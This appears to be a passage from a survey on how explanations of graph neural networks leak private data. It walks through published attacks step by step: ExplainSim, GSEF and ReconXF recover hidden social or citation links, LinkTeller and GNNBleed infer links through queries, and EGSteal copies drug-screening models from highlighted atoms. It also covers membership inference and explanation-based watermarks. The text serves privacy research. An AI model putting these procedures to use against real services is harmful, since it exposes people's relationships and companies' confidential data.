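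These scores depend on the links as well as the features, because the model used both. The product department can therefore try to work backwards from the scores to the links. This risk is easy to miss, because the department supplied the features itself.

### Why linked people get similar explanations

Under homophily, the model tends to give linked people the same label, often based on the same features. Two linked papers about neural networks might both get high scores for the word "neuron".

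Gradients also depend on the links more directly. In a two-layer network, the first layer passes Ana's features to her friends, and the second passes their updated numbers back to her. Her features therefore affect her output through her own numbers and those of her friends, so her gradient is a weighted sum with one term for her and one for each friend. If Ana and Ben are friends, both gradients include a term for Ana and a term for Ben. If they are not friends and have no friends in common, their gradients share no terms, although they may still be similar for other reasons.

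### Comparing explanations directly

Olatunji and Funke's simplest attack, ExplainSim, needs only the explanations. It measures the similarity of every pair of explanations and guesses that the most similar pairs are links. Suppose an explainer returns these masks, where 1 marks an important feature:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finn | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
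| Gita | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

ExplainSim uses cosine similarity. For masks of 0s and 1s, this is the number of features marked for both people, divided by the square root of the product of the numbers marked for each:

- Finn and Gita: 2/√(3 × 2) = 0.82
- Finn and Hal: 1/√(3 × 2) = 0.41
- Gita and Hal: 0/√(2 × 2) = 0

An attacker who accepts pairs with a similarity above 0.5 would guess one link, between Finn and Gita. The method also works on continuous scores. It ignores their overall size, so the explanations (0.2, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.2) have a similarity of 1.

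### Searching for a graph that fits

Olatunji and Funke's more elaborate attack, GSEF, also uses the features and labels. It looks for a graph that makes all of this information easy to predict:

1. Make two tables with an entry for every pair of people. Fill one with the similarity of their features and the other with the similarity of their explanations.
2. Add the tables together, keep each entry between 0 and 1, and treat it as the probability of a link. Draw a graph using these probabilities.
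3. Corrupt some of the features and explanations. For yes-or-no data, change 20% of the 1s to 0s. For other data, add random noise to 20% of the values.
4. Train neural networks to restore the original features and explanations with the help of the drawn graph.
5. Train another GNN to predict the known labels from the features and the same graph.
6. Adjust the tables to reduce the total error, and repeat from step 2.

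The total error is

L = L_features + L_explanations + L_labels

where the first two terms measure mistakes in restoring the data and the third measures mistakes in predicting labels. If step 3 erased Gita's mark for feature 1, a link to Finn would help the network restore it, because Finn's mask still has that mark. A link to Hal would not help. Training therefore raises the probability of a link between Finn and Gita.

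### Results for six explainers

Olatunji and Funke attacked a two-layer GNN on three graphs. Cora and CoraML are citation networks, with 1,433 yes-or-no features per paper in Cora and 300 continuous ones in CoraML. Bitcoin is a network of trading accounts whose users rate how much they trust each other, with only eight features per account.

Four attacks without explanations served as baselines:

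| Attack | What the attacker uses | Cora | CoraML | Bitcoin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FeatureSim | Features | 0.799 | 0.706 | 0.535 |
| LSA | Features, labels and the model's predictions | 0.795 | 0.725 | 0.532 |
| SLAPS | Features and labels | 0.736 | 0.649 | 0.597 |
| GraphMI | Features, labels and the model's parameters | 0.856 | 0.808 | 0.585 |

*AUC for telling linked pairs from unlinked pairs.*

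The attacks with explanations gave these results:

| Explainer | Cora: ExplainSim | Cora: GSEF | CoraML: ExplainSim | CoraML: GSEF | Bitcoin: ExplainSim | Bitcoin: GSEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad | 0.984 | 0.948 | 0.890 | 0.902 | 0.681 | 0.700 |
| Grad × input | 0.984 | 0.949 | 0.903 | 0.887 | 0.681 | 0.709 |
| Zorro (hard mask) | 0.871 | 0.884 | 0.806 | 0.776 | 0.427 | 0.537 |
| Zorro (soft mask) | 0.908 | 0.918 | 0.732 | 0.776 | 0.484 | 0.598 |
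| GraphLIME | 0.505 | 0.730 | 0.520 | 0.681 | 0.504 | 0.542 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.537 | 0.762 | 0.484 | 0.700 | 0.551 | 0.590 |

On Cora, an attacker who compared gradients reached an AUC of 0.984, while one who compared the features themselves reached 0.799. The gradient attack even outperformed GraphMI, which needs full access to the model.

The gradients must reveal more than each paper's label. About 81% of Cora's links join papers with the same label. If the seven labels were equally common, about 14% of unlinked pairs would also share a label. Ranking pairs only by whether their labels match would then give an AUC of about 0.83, well below 0.984.

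Comparing GSEF with SLAPS measures marginal leakage more closely, because GSEF is built on SLAPS and adds the explanations. On Cora, adding gradients raised the AUC from 0.736 to 0.948. Adding GNNExplainer's scores raised it only to 0.762, and adding GraphLIME's lowered it to 0.730. With either of these two explainers, an attacker on Cora would do better by ignoring the explanations and comparing the features.

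Some of the GSEF results are unstable. In the main experiment, Olatunji and Funke trained the attack ten times and tested each version on one set of pairs. When they tested every version on all ten sets, the AUC with gradients fell from 0.902 to 0.801 on CoraML and from 0.700 to 0.563 on Bitcoin. The Cora result barely changed. ExplainSim has no random training, so it did not need this check.

The attacker does not need explanations for every node. With gradients for a random 30% of Cora's papers, ExplainSim still reached an AUC of 0.881 and GSEF 0.916 on the links among those papers. The attacker can also do without true labels on Cora, since using the model's predicted labels instead lowered GSEF's AUC with gradients only from 0.948 to 0.927.

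### Explanations that leak without informing

As mentioned earlier, gradients leaked the most despite being among the least faithful explanations. The results on Cora also show how many features each explainer emphasised. Olatunji and Funke measured this with entropy, which is low when a few features hold most of the score and high when the score is spread evenly. Raising e to the power of the entropy converts it to a rough number of features:

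| Explainer | Faithfulness | Entropy | Rough number of features | ExplainSim AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad | 0.23 | 3.99 | 54 | 0.984 |
| Grad × input | 0.19 | 3.99 | 54 | 0.984 |
| Zorro (hard mask) | 0.89 | 1.83 | 6 | 0.871 |
| Zorro (soft mask) | 0.98 | 2.49 | 12 | 0.908 |
| GraphLIME | 0.19 | 0.88 | 2 | 0.505 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.74 | 7.27 | All 1,433 | 0.537 |

GraphLIME's explanations were as unfaithful as the gradients, but ExplainSim could infer almost nothing from them, so low faithfulness does not itself cause leakage. Each contained about two features, too few to tell most pairs of papers apart.

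GNNExplainer had the opposite problem. With 1,433 features, the highest possible entropy is ln 1,433 = 7.27, and its masks scored 7.27. They gave every feature nearly the same importance, so users could learn almost nothing about which words mattered, and ExplainSim had almost nothing to compare. The same was true on CoraML, where the entropy was 5.70 and the maximum is ln 300 = 5.70. These results are therefore poor evidence that GNNExplainer is safe, because a version that produced informative feature masks could leak much more. When Sahoo and colleagues attacked noisy explanations in 2026, GNNExplainer leaked more than gradients on Cora.

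The faithfulness scores may also understate how faithful gradients are. The test uses the explanation's scores as a mask, but a gradient is a rate of change and was not designed for this use, so it could describe the model's slope correctly and still fail the test.

Zorro's explanations were highly faithful but also leaked substantial information. On Cora, its soft mask was more faithful than its hard mask and leaked more, while on CoraML the hard mask was higher on both measures. Olatunji and Funke see this as the expected trade-off between useful explanations and privacy, although two versions of one explainer on two graphs are too few to establish a general rule.

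### Why the attack struggled on Bitcoin

Olatunji and Funke first attribute the poor results on Bitcoin to its eight features and two labels, which give an attacker little to compare. But ExplainSim with gradients reached 0.861 on their Credit graph, which has only 13 features and two labels.

A bigger difference between the Credit and Bitcoin graphs is whether linked people resemble each other. Predicting links by comparing features gave an AUC of 0.720 on Credit and 0.535 on Bitcoin. The Credit graph links people whose spending and payment patterns are similar, so its links partly reflect their features. Bitcoin's links are ratings from −10 to +10, and some record total distrust, so a trustworthy account can be linked to a fraudster it warns others about, even though the two have little in common.

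Some of the failed attacks on Bitcoin did find a signal, but they tended to rank unlinked pairs above linked ones. GSE, a version of GSEF that uses explanations and labels but not features, had an AUC of 0.229 with gradients. Reversing its ranking would give 0.771, higher than any Bitcoin result in the table. In the more thorough tests, the reversed figure was 0.735. An attacker who knew a few real links could tell that the ranking needed reversing. It's unclear how much of this signal comes from the explanations, because GSE scored almost as low with GraphLIME, whose explanations on their own were no better than guessing.

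GNNs trained on the reconstructed Bitcoin graphs usually classified accounts accurately, even though the attacks recovered few of the true links reliably. This is possible because GSEF favors graphs that help with prediction, and many incorrect graphs can do that.

### What a high AUC means for a whole network

Olatunji and Funke tested their attacks on equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs, but only one pair in 675 is linked in the full Cora dataset.

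Suppose an attack flags 90% of linked pairs and 5% of unlinked ones. (These rates are an illustration, not a result from the experiments.) Its accuracy looks very different in the two settings:

| | Balanced test | All of Cora |
|---|---|---|
| Linked pairs | 5,429 | 5,429 |
| Unlinked pairs | 5,429 | 3,659,849 |
| Links correctly flagged | 4,886 | 4,886 |
| Unlinked pairs wrongly flagged | 271 | 182,992 |
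| Share of flagged pairs that are links | 95% | 2.6% |

In Cora, an average paper has four links, and the attack would flag three or four of them along with about 135 false ones. For half of the pairs it flagged across the graph to be real links, its false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.13%.

Similarly, the AUC of 0.984 means that a random unlinked pair outranks a random link 1.6% of the time. If the unlinked pairs in the test were typical, about 58,600 unlinked pairs in the full graph would outrank a link, on average. A few badly ranked links could account for much of that average, so the top of the list might still be accurate, but we can't tell from the AUC.

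Even a list that is 2.6% correct can help an attacker, because a flagged pair is about 18 times as likely to be a link as a random pair. Someone who already suspects that two people know each other could use the attack's result as further evidence.

Random test pairs may also be too easy. In *GNNBleed*, Song, Kabir and Mehnaz (2025) point out that most unlinked pairs are far apart in the graph, so even a simple attack can rule them out. They instead test whether an attack can tell a person's friends from friends of friends. Attacks that compared predictions had F1 scores of around 0.2 in these tests. (F1 combines precision and recall, and is low if either is low.) ExplainSim might have similar trouble, because friends of friends have at least one friend in common and so share a term in their gradients. Olatunji and Funke's random pairs would rarely reveal this weakness.

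### Hiding the features but publishing the explanations

An operator might add noise to features and labels before sharing them but leave the explanations exact to keep them useful. *ReconXF* (Sahoo, Joshi and Mishra, 2025) gives the example of a social platform that looks for users who spread misinformation. The platform gives outside auditors differentially private features and labels, along with the exact explanation of each user's classification. A malicious auditor then tries to recover who interacts with whom.

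Their attack, ReconXF, follows GSEF but tries to remove the effects of the noise:

1. Correct the features for any systematic distortion. The privacy mechanism shifts their values in a predictable way, so the attacker can reverse the shift on average.
2. Combine each person's features with those of their neighbours in the current guess at the graph, and repeat this for several steps. Independent errors tend to cancel out. For example, averaging over 25 people reduces a typical error of 10 to 2.
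3. Randomly alter the attack's own predicted labels before comparing them with the noisy labels. This makes the attack less likely to invent links to explain wrong labels.
4. Adjust the graph to reduce the same three errors as in GSEF.

Step 2 works best if the guessed neighbours resemble each other, so a good first guess from the explanations makes the features more useful. A second version, ReconX, uses only the explanations and noisy labels.

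The experiments used a very strict privacy budget of ε = 0.01 for both features and labels. The table gives the results with gradient explanations, and the last column adds ExplainSim's results from Olatunji and Funke's experiments:

| Dataset | GSEF, exact data | GSEF, noisy data | ReconXF, noisy data | ReconX, noisy labels | ExplainSim, explanations only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.922 | 0.910 | 0.944 | 0.959 | 0.984 |
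| CiteSeer | 0.969 | 0.959 | 0.982 | 0.969 | 0.991 |
| PubMed | 0.753 | 0.727 | 0.729 | 0.760 | 0.987 |
| Bitcoin | 0.597 | 0.492 | 0.600 | 0.531 | 0.681 |

The noise stopped an attacker who had no explanations, reducing the AUC of SLAPS on Cora from 0.720 to 0.525. It also worked when the explanations leaked little, reducing the AUC of GSEF with GraphLIME from 0.730 to 0.512. But with gradient explanations, the AUC of GSEF on Cora fell by only 0.012, because the explanations still revealed the links.

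Sahoo and colleagues describe similarity-based attacks as insufficient in this setting, but they did not run ExplainSim. It uses neither features nor labels, so noise in them can't affect it. Its scores from earlier experiments are higher than those of ReconXF and ReconX on all four datasets, by more than 0.2 on PubMed. The experiments were separate, so small differences mean little, but GSEF scored similarly on exact data in both. An attacker with exact gradients would probably do better to compare them directly than to clean up the noisy data.

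The ReconX results support the same conclusion. At ε = 0.01, the true label can be at most about 1% more likely to appear than any other label, so the noisy labels contain almost no information. ReconX still reached 0.959 on Cora, and nearly all of that performance must have come from the explanations.

Some explanations also undo the noise in the features. Grad × input multiplies each gradient by the exact value of the feature, so a feature with a value of 0 always gets a score of 0. In Cora, where each feature records whether a paper contains a word, any nonzero score reveals that the word is present, so adding noise to the published list of words would achieve little.

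On a much larger graph of 169,343 papers, ReconXF scored about 0.51 with gradients. GSEF ran out of memory, since a table covering every pair of papers would need almost 29 billion entries. ReconXF avoided this problem by using a simpler method to propose links here, so its score may reflect the limits of the attack more than the safety of the explanations.

### Stealing links from predictions alone

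Attackers can also find hidden links without explanations, by looking for pairs of people for whom the model makes similar predictions. He, Jia and colleagues (2020) introduced attacks of this kind in *Stealing Links from Graph Neural Networks*. Across eight datasets and eight levels of background knowledge, the AUC exceeded 0.95 in multiple cases. The LSA baseline above is one of these attacks.

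Wu, Long and colleagues (2021), in *LinkTeller*, attack a service with the same division of data as in Olatunji and Funke's company. Their attacker changes one person's features slightly and watches whose predictions move. In the earlier example of Ana, Ben and Cleo, where Ben is friends with both of the others, raising Cleo's feature from 6 to 6.6 changes the final numbers as follows:

| | Before | After | Change |
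|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Ben | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.17 |

Ben's number changes more than Ana's, so the attacker ranks the real link between Ben and Cleo above the false one between Ana and Cleo. In a one-layer network, any change would prove a link. With two layers, a change proves only that two people are within two steps of each other, but the attacker can still rule out most pairs.

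LinkTeller in effect computes its own explanation by estimating how strongly one person's prediction depends on another's features. An attacker could do this even if the service returned no explanations, as long as it allowed repeated queries with altered features.

Wu and colleagues tested every pair among 500 randomly chosen nodes, so their results reflect how rare links really are. The attacker knew roughly how many links to expect:

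| Graph | LinkTeller: precision | LinkTeller: recall | Comparing predictions: precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitch users in Russia | 72% | 79% | 0% |
| Twitch users in France | 84% | 78% | 0% |
| Protein interactions | 90% | 92% | 0.3% |

If the attacker guessed four times too many links on the Russian graph, recall rose to 98% but precision fell to 23%.

Comparing predictions failed almost completely here, although it had worked well for He and colleagues. Much of the difference may be because Wu and colleagues looked for links among people the model had not seen in training, where similar predictions are a weaker sign of a link. *Link Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (2024) found that models able to handle new people still reveal links in their training graph through their predictions, even to an attacker who knows nothing about the graph's structure.

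LinkTeller has trouble when other people also change the graph. Lou, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *GRID*, describe how an ordinary user's new link could alter a prediction at the wrong moment and make an attacker infer a link that doesn't exist. The GNNBleed attack is designed for such networks. Its attacker can't query the targets directly but can create accounts and link them to the targets, as a clinic might book an appointment for a new patient:

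1. Link one new account to the target and two to the candidate, the person who may be linked to the target.
2. Change the features of one of the candidate's two new accounts.
3. Compare how the predictions for the other two new accounts change.
4. Infer a link if they change in a similar way.

The attack uses the pattern of the changes rather than their size, which other users' activity can easily alter. Repeating the test up to 15 times also helps separate the attacker's effect from that of other users. Song and colleagues report F1 scores of up to 0.8 on changing graphs, compared with around 0.2 for earlier methods. On one social network, with a threshold based on outside knowledge, the attack found 67% of links with 88% precision.

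The extra risk from explanations therefore depends on what else the attacker can do. LinkTeller needs a service that accepts altered features, and GNNBleed needs one that accepts new accounts and links. Lou and colleagues note that attacks that add new people don't work on models tied to a fixed graph. ExplainSim needs no queries once the attacker has the explanations. An attacker can't run LinkTeller or GNNBleed on a fixed, published file of predictions, but adding exact gradients to that file could reveal many of the links.

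## Copying drug-screening models from highlighted atoms

Users of a drug-screening service supply the molecules, so the service has no hidden links to leak. The company that runs it has other secrets: the compounds in its collection, the results of its laboratory tests on them (assays), and the rule its model has learned for predicting what a compound does from its structure. Krüger, Östman and colleagues (2025) note in *Publishing neural networks in drug discovery might compromise training data privacy* that this data is slow and expensive to produce, so companies are reluctant to release it. Companies also benefit when outsiders use and test their models. An online service seems to solve the problem by giving outsiders predictions while the company keeps the model and the data.

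Explanations weaken this arrangement. Suppose a competitor submits a compound and the service predicts that it causes mutations. Without an explanation, the competitor might have to submit dozens of variants to find out why. If the service highlights a nitro group (one nitrogen and two oxygen atoms) attached to a carbon ring, the competitor knows which part to replace. Chemists already know that this group often makes compounds mutagenic, so this highlight reveals little of value. A highlight from a model trained on unpublished assays could be worth much more, since the competitor would otherwise have to run the assays.

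Highlights also contain more information than decisions do. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, while a ranking of 30 atoms by importance can carry up to 108 bits. Real rankings carry less, because similar molecules tend to have similar rankings, but they still give an attacker more to train on than decisions do.

### How EGSteal uses the order of the atoms

Ma and colleagues designed an attack called EGSteal to exploit this. They released the paper in June 2025 and later retitled it *Do Explanations Increase the Risk of Decision Logic Leakage*. The attack has four steps:

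1. Collect molecules similar to those in the target's training data. These are the shadow data.
2. Submit some of them to the service, and save the predicted class and the importance score of every atom.
3. Create extra training molecules by altering atoms with low scores.
4. Train a surrogate to predict the same classes and to rank the atoms in the same order.

The attack copies the order because explainers use different scales. If the target scores two atoms 80 and 30 and the surrogate scores them 0.8 and 0.3, they agree on which atom matters more, but a loss based on the difference between the scores would treat the surrogate as badly wrong. EGSteal instead computes a loss for each pair of atoms i and j:

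R = −r × ln σ(Δ) − (1 − r) × ln(1 − σ(Δ))

Here r is 1 if the target ranks atom i above atom j and 0 otherwise. Δ is the surrogate's score for i minus its score for j, and σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + e^−Δ) turns that difference into a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose the target ranks a nitrogen atom above a carbon atom, so r = 1. Early in training, the surrogate scores the nitrogen 0.2 and the carbon 0.7. Then Δ = −0.5, σ(Δ) = 0.38 and the loss is 0.97. Training reduces the loss by raising the nitrogen's score and lowering the carbon's. When the scores reach 1.1 and 0.1, Δ = 1, σ(Δ) = 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. The attack averages this loss over every pair of atoms, or 435 pairs for a molecule with 30 atoms. It then multiplies the average by a weight λ and adds the surrogate's error in predicting the target's classes.

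The surrogate needs its own explainer to produce these scores. Ma and colleagues chose Graph-CAM because it needs no separate training and lets the attacker calculate how each of the surrogate's weights affects the scores, which is necessary for training on the ranking loss.

The extra molecules in step 3 let the attacker train on more examples without sending more queries. In a molecule with 20 atoms, the attacker might take the four with the lowest scores and delete two of them at random, or change some of their bonds. The new molecule keeps the original class, and the remaining atoms keep their scores. The new molecule may be chemically impossible, but this doesn't matter because the attacker never submits it.

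This step assumes that low-scoring atoms don't affect the prediction. If the explanation is unfaithful, some of the new molecules will have the wrong class. Even with a faithful explanation, deleting an atom changes the numbers that a graph neural network computes for neighbouring atoms, some of which may be important. Ma and colleagues found that moderate alteration worked best.

### Results on seven molecular datasets

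Ma and colleagues trained target models on 40% of each dataset, gave the attacker another 40% as shadow data and kept 20% for testing. In most tests, the attacker submitted 30% of the shadow data. For NCI1, which contains 4,110 compounds, this is about 490 queries. They compared EGSteal with six other attacks:

| Dataset | What the target predicts | Agreement: best other attack | Agreement: EGSteal | Rank correlation: best other attack | Rank correlation: EGSteal |
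|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCI1 | Activity against lung cancer cells | 80.4% | 87.8% | 18.6% | 42.4% |
| NCI109 | Activity against ovarian cancer cells | 76.7% | 86.0% | 14.9% | 35.6% |
| AIDS | Activity against HIV | 88.3% | 93.3% | 36.6% | 62.9% |
| Mutagenicity | Whether a compound causes mutations | 85.1% | 88.8% | 29.3% | 45.0% |
| HIV | Whether a compound stops HIV replicating | 97.6% | 95.5% | 15.9% | 37.4% |
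| Tox21 | Activation of a receptor linked to toxicity | 89.4% | 88.5% | 12.0% | 45.0% |
| BACE | Inhibition of an enzyme linked to Alzheimer's disease | 62.4% | 64.9% | 4.1% | 12.4% |

Rank correlation is the share of atom pairs that the surrogate and the target put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a rank correlation of 42.4% on NCI1 means that they ordered 71% of pairs the same way, compared with 59% for the next-best attack and 50% for guessing.

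The best other attack on NCI1 came from Shen, He and colleagues, in *Model Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks*. Their attack learns from the target's numerical score for each class and uses no explanations. A simpler surrogate trained only on the target's predictions reached 76.2% agreement, 11.6 percentage points below EGSteal.

That difference is closer to marginal leakage, because everything EGSteal adds to the simple surrogate depends on explanations. Altering training molecules might help even if the attacker chose the atoms at random, which Ma and colleagues did not test directly. Another attack in the comparison, EfficientGNN, alters graphs without using explanations and reached 77.4%, so altering graphs without explanations probably accounts for little of the gain. A gradient-matching attack adapted from the image attacks described earlier reached only 76.6%.

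In a student poster, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Defensive Mechanisms Against Model Extraction Attacks*, Muñoz and Dong repeated the attack on the same datasets and got results close to the original ones.

### Where the copies were poor

The last three datasets in the table were harder. Their target models had learned from other chemical data before Ma and colleagues adapted them to each task, and an attacker can't easily recover all of that knowledge from a limited number of queries. AUC, here for telling compounds with the property from those without it, shows how good the copies were at their actual job:

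| Dataset | Target model | EGSteal | Best other attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCI1 | 0.817 | 0.807 | 0.774 |
| HIV | 0.789 | 0.660 | 0.627 |
| Tox21 | 0.837 | 0.763 | 0.756 |
| BACE | 0.871 | 0.742 | 0.717 |

On NCI1, the copy was almost as good as the original. On HIV, it was much worse, even though it agreed with the target on 95.5% of compounds. (The attacker queried only 10% of the shadow data for HIV because the dataset is larger.)

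A surrogate can easily reach high agreement with the target on the HIV dataset because very few of the compounds are active. The attack by Shen and colleagues had an agreement of 97.56% in all five runs, most likely because its surrogate labeled every compound inactive. If the target labels 24 of 1,000 compounds active, such a surrogate agrees with it on the other 976 but is useless for finding drugs. EGSteal's agreement may be lower only because its surrogate labeled some compounds active.

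Agreement is also misleading on BACE. The surrogate trained only on the target's predictions agreed with the target on 28.7% of compounds. Because the predictions are binary, reversing every one the surrogate made would have raised agreement to 71.3%, above EGSteal's 64.9%.

EGSteal also depends on the attacker having suitable molecules. When Ma and colleagues attacked a model trained on NCI109 using shadow data from the AIDS dataset, whose molecules have a different structure, the rank correlation was only 6.7%. This means the surrogate put about 53% of atom pairs in the right order, barely better than guessing. Without explanations, the correlation was −0.8%.

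### The advantage of using the same explainer

Ma and colleagues assume that the attacker knows neither the target's architecture nor its explainer. In the main experiments, however, the surrogate matched the target on both. Each was a graph isomorphism network (GIN), a type of GNN that adds up the numbers of neighbouring nodes, and each used Graph-CAM. The gains were usually smaller when the target used a different explainer:

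| Target's explainer | NCI1 | NCI109 | AIDS | Mutagenicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph-CAM | +11.6 | +11.6 | +5.6 | +8.1 |
| Grad-CAM | +10.3 | +11.0 | +4.5 | +1.1 |
| Grad | +2.0 | +4.1 | +0.8 | +0.5 |
| GNNExplainer | +2.3 | +3.4 | −1.2 | +1.7 |
| PGExplainer | +2.1 | +3.6 | −1.6 | +1.9 |

*Change in agreement, in percentage points, compared with a surrogate trained only on predictions.*

Grad-CAM's results are not independent evidence that the attack works with other explainers. In the formulas that Ma and colleagues give, the model averages the atoms' final numbers and applies a linear classifier, so Grad-CAM's scores are Graph-CAM's scores multiplied by a constant, with negative scores replaced by 0. With the other three explainers, the gains were at most about four points, and results often varied by one or two points between runs. On the AIDS dataset, explanations from GNNExplainer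 and PGExplainer slightly reduced agreement.

PGExplainer trains a network to score the edges of many graphs, and Ma and colleagues gave each atom the average score of its bonds. On the AIDS dataset, training a surrogate on these scores raised the rank correlation by 70 points but lowered the surrogate's agreement with the service's decisions. A surrogate can learn to reproduce a service's highlights without matching its decisions any better. Rank correlation is therefore weak evidence that the attacker has stolen the model's reasoning, especially since EGSteal trains directly on the ranking and most of the other attacks don't.

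The results also depended on the target's architecture. Ma and colleagues attacked graph convolutional networks (GCNs), which average neighbouring nodes' numbers instead of adding them, while still using a GIN as the surrogate. EGSteal's agreement on NCI1 was 85.9%, the same as the best other attack and only 0.5 points above the simple surrogate. On AIDS and Mutagenicity, the best other attack had slightly higher agreement. The highlights still helped the surrogate rank atoms. EGSteal's rank correlation on NCI1 was 37.0%, compared with 10.8% for the best other attack.

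A competitor might still want to copy the highlights even if the surrogate made no better predictions, because a chemist could use an accurate ranking of a molecule's atoms to choose which part to modify. But the large gains in agreement between the two models' highlights come mainly from cases where the attacker's model and explainer happen to resemble the target's.

### Copying graph models without explanations

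Attackers can also copy GNNs efficiently by choosing their queries well. Podhajski, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models*, do this by splitting a GNN into an encoder, which turns each node's features and neighbours into a list of numbers, and a head, which turns those numbers into a class. The attack works as follows:

1. Build an encoder without querying the target. If the target can handle new nodes, use an encoder with random weights. If it works on one fixed graph, train the encoder on the attacker's unlabelled data.
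2. Run the attacker's nodes through the encoder and sort the results into as many clusters as there are queries available.
3. Query one node from each cluster, so that the queries cover the whole range of the data.
4. Train a head on the answers.

Even a random encoder combines each node's features with those of its neighbours. In earlier research that Podhajski and colleagues cite, a random encoder with a trained head classified Reddit posts with 93.3% accuracy, compared with 94.0% for a trained encoder. On Cora, a fixed graph, the accuracies were 69.3% and 82.3%, so the attack trains the encoder in such cases.

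On a network of physics researchers, the attack produced a surrogate with 91% accuracy from 100 queries. The best earlier attack needed about 5,000 queries to reach similar accuracy and also required the target's internal numbers for each node. Some of the surrogate's accuracy comes from the attacker's own data, because the encoder contains nothing taken from the target. *CEGA* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) also aims to reduce the number of queries needed to copy a GNN.

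EGSteal's queries are a random sample of the shadow data. Magara and colleagues found that a better attack without explanations could remove the apparent advantage of using LIME and SHAP on tabular data. Explanations might also lose their apparent advantage on molecules if the attacker selected the molecules carefully instead of at random. Podhajski and colleagues' experiments don't show whether this would happen, because their models classify the nodes of one network, while a screening model classifies whole molecules.

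### Finding out which compounds a company tested

A competitor with a promising compound may want to know whether another company has already tested it. Krüger and colleagues tried to answer this kind of question by applying membership inference to models that predict molecular properties. Such an attack can confirm that a compound was in the training data, but it can't reveal compounds the attacker doesn't already know.

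They tested two attacks, one of them the likelihood-ratio method described earlier, on four public datasets with 859 to 137,853 training molecules each. They required each attack to use a threshold high enough that it never mistook a molecule from outside the training data for one inside it.

On the smallest dataset, which records whether molecules can pass from the blood into the brain, the two attacks typically identified between 9 and 26 of the 859 training molecules, while guessing would have identified two. On larger datasets, the share was lower and only one attack beat guessing. The attacks often identified different molecules, so an attacker could find more by using both.

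The molecules that leaked tended to be the most valuable ones. In a typical screen, most compounds are inactive, and the company is looking for the few active ones. On the smallest dataset, the attacks were about three times as likely to identify a molecule from the rarer class as an average molecule. On the two largest datasets, they were up to 20 times as likely with some ways of representing molecules. Molecules unlike any others in the training data were also usually easier to identify, though the risk did not rise steadily with how unusual they were.

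Graph neural networks (GNNs), which represent molecules as graphs, leaked the least. On average, they exposed 66% fewer training molecules than models that read a molecule as a string of text or as a list of the small structures it contains. On the two largest datasets, GNNs were the only models from which neither attack could identify more training molecules than guessing would. Lower accuracy did not seem to explain this. When Krüger and colleagues let the attacks mistake one in 1,000 molecules outside the training data for training molecules, GNNs still leaked the least, but one attack beat guessing even on the larger datasets.

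These attacks use the model's predictions, not its explanations, so they don't measure how much highlighted atoms would help an attacker. But they need the model's raw class scores, which highlights can reveal. If a model averages its atoms' numbers, as in Ma and colleagues' formulas, the average of the Graph-CAM scores is the model's score for the predicted class, apart from any constant the classifier adds. Without such a constant, a molecule with three atoms scored 0.8, 0.3 and −0.2 has a class score of 0.3. A service that returned only "active" and these three numbers would therefore also reveal how strongly its model favored that answer.

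The service could avoid this by publishing only the ranking of the atoms by score, but that would not stop EGSteal, which uses only the ranking.

Companies that publish the model itself also risk exposing its training data. Lin, Dai and colleagues (2025) warn in *Stealing Training Graphs from Graph Neural Networks* that a GNN's parameters can leak the graphs it was trained on.

### Using explanations to prove theft

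A company that suspects a competitor of copying its model needs evidence. One option is a watermark, a secret pattern that the owner trains into the model and can later test for. Many watermarks make the model give a particular wrong answer to secret inputs. But every model makes some mistakes, so a thief can present a few ordinary ones as a watermark and claim to be the owner.

Downer, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Watermarking Graph Neural Networks via Explanations for Ownership Protection*, put the pattern in the model's explanations instead. Their explainer takes a group of nodes and gives each feature a positive or negative score for its influence on the predictions for that group. The owner then proceeds as follows:

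1. Choose several secret groups of training nodes, four by default.
2. Choose a random pattern of pluses and minuses for some of the features.
3. Train the model to classify nodes correctly and, at the same time, to make the explanation of every secret group follow the pattern.
4. To test a suspect model, give it the secret groups, compute an explanation for each from the model's class probabilities, and count the features whose sign is the same in all of them.
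5. Compare this count with the counts for 1,000 random selections of groups.

If each sign were a coin toss, four groups would all match on a given feature with a probability of 2 × 0.5⁴, or one in eight. For Amazon Photo, a network of products with 745 features, this predicts about 93 matches, with a standard deviation of 9. If the owner's groups had 120 matches, the count would be three standard deviations above average, and random groups would have at least that many matches about 0.15% of the time. Downer and colleagues accept a claim of ownership if this percentage, the p-value, is below 1%.

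The verifier computes the explanations, so a thief can't avoid the test by switching them off. Returning only the predicted class might avoid it, because the test needs probabilities.

With at least three secret groups, Downer and colleagues' method gave a p-value below 0.1% on all the networks tested. On MUTAG, a small set of molecules, it needed six groups to get below 0.1%. The p-values with four and five groups, 3.9% and 3.7%, were too high to prove ownership. Downer and colleagues also applied an earlier method, which puts watermarks in explanations of image models, to a citation network, but it failed, with a p-value of 89%.

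A false claimant could also pass the test by luck, without finding the secret groups. By design, about one in 100 random selections passes the 1% threshold, so someone who tried 300 selections in private would have a 95% chance of finding one that passed. This is possible even though Downer and colleagues show that finding the secret groups is practically impossible, since there are about 6 × 10²⁴⁵ ways to choose four groups of the right size from Amazon Photo.

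A much stricter threshold would prevent this. If the count had to be six standard deviations above average, random selections would pass only about once in a billion attempts. Fresh watermarks on three citation networks averaged between 7.7 and 13.2 standard deviations, so they would normally pass. After further training on new data, the averages fell to 7.8, 3.6 and 5.3, so only one would still pass. The owner could instead register the secret groups with a third party before releasing the model.

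### What removes the watermark

Downer and colleagues tested several ways in which a thief might remove the mark:

| What the thief does | Effect on the watermark |
|---|---|
| Sets some of the model's weights to zero | Usually survives until accuracy drops |
| Continues training at a tenth of the original learning rate | Survives at least 25 passes through the data in the main tests |
| Continues training at the full learning rate | Disappears quickly, but accuracy on the original data also drops |
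| Averages the model's weights with those of a further-trained copy | Survives, with p-values below 1% |
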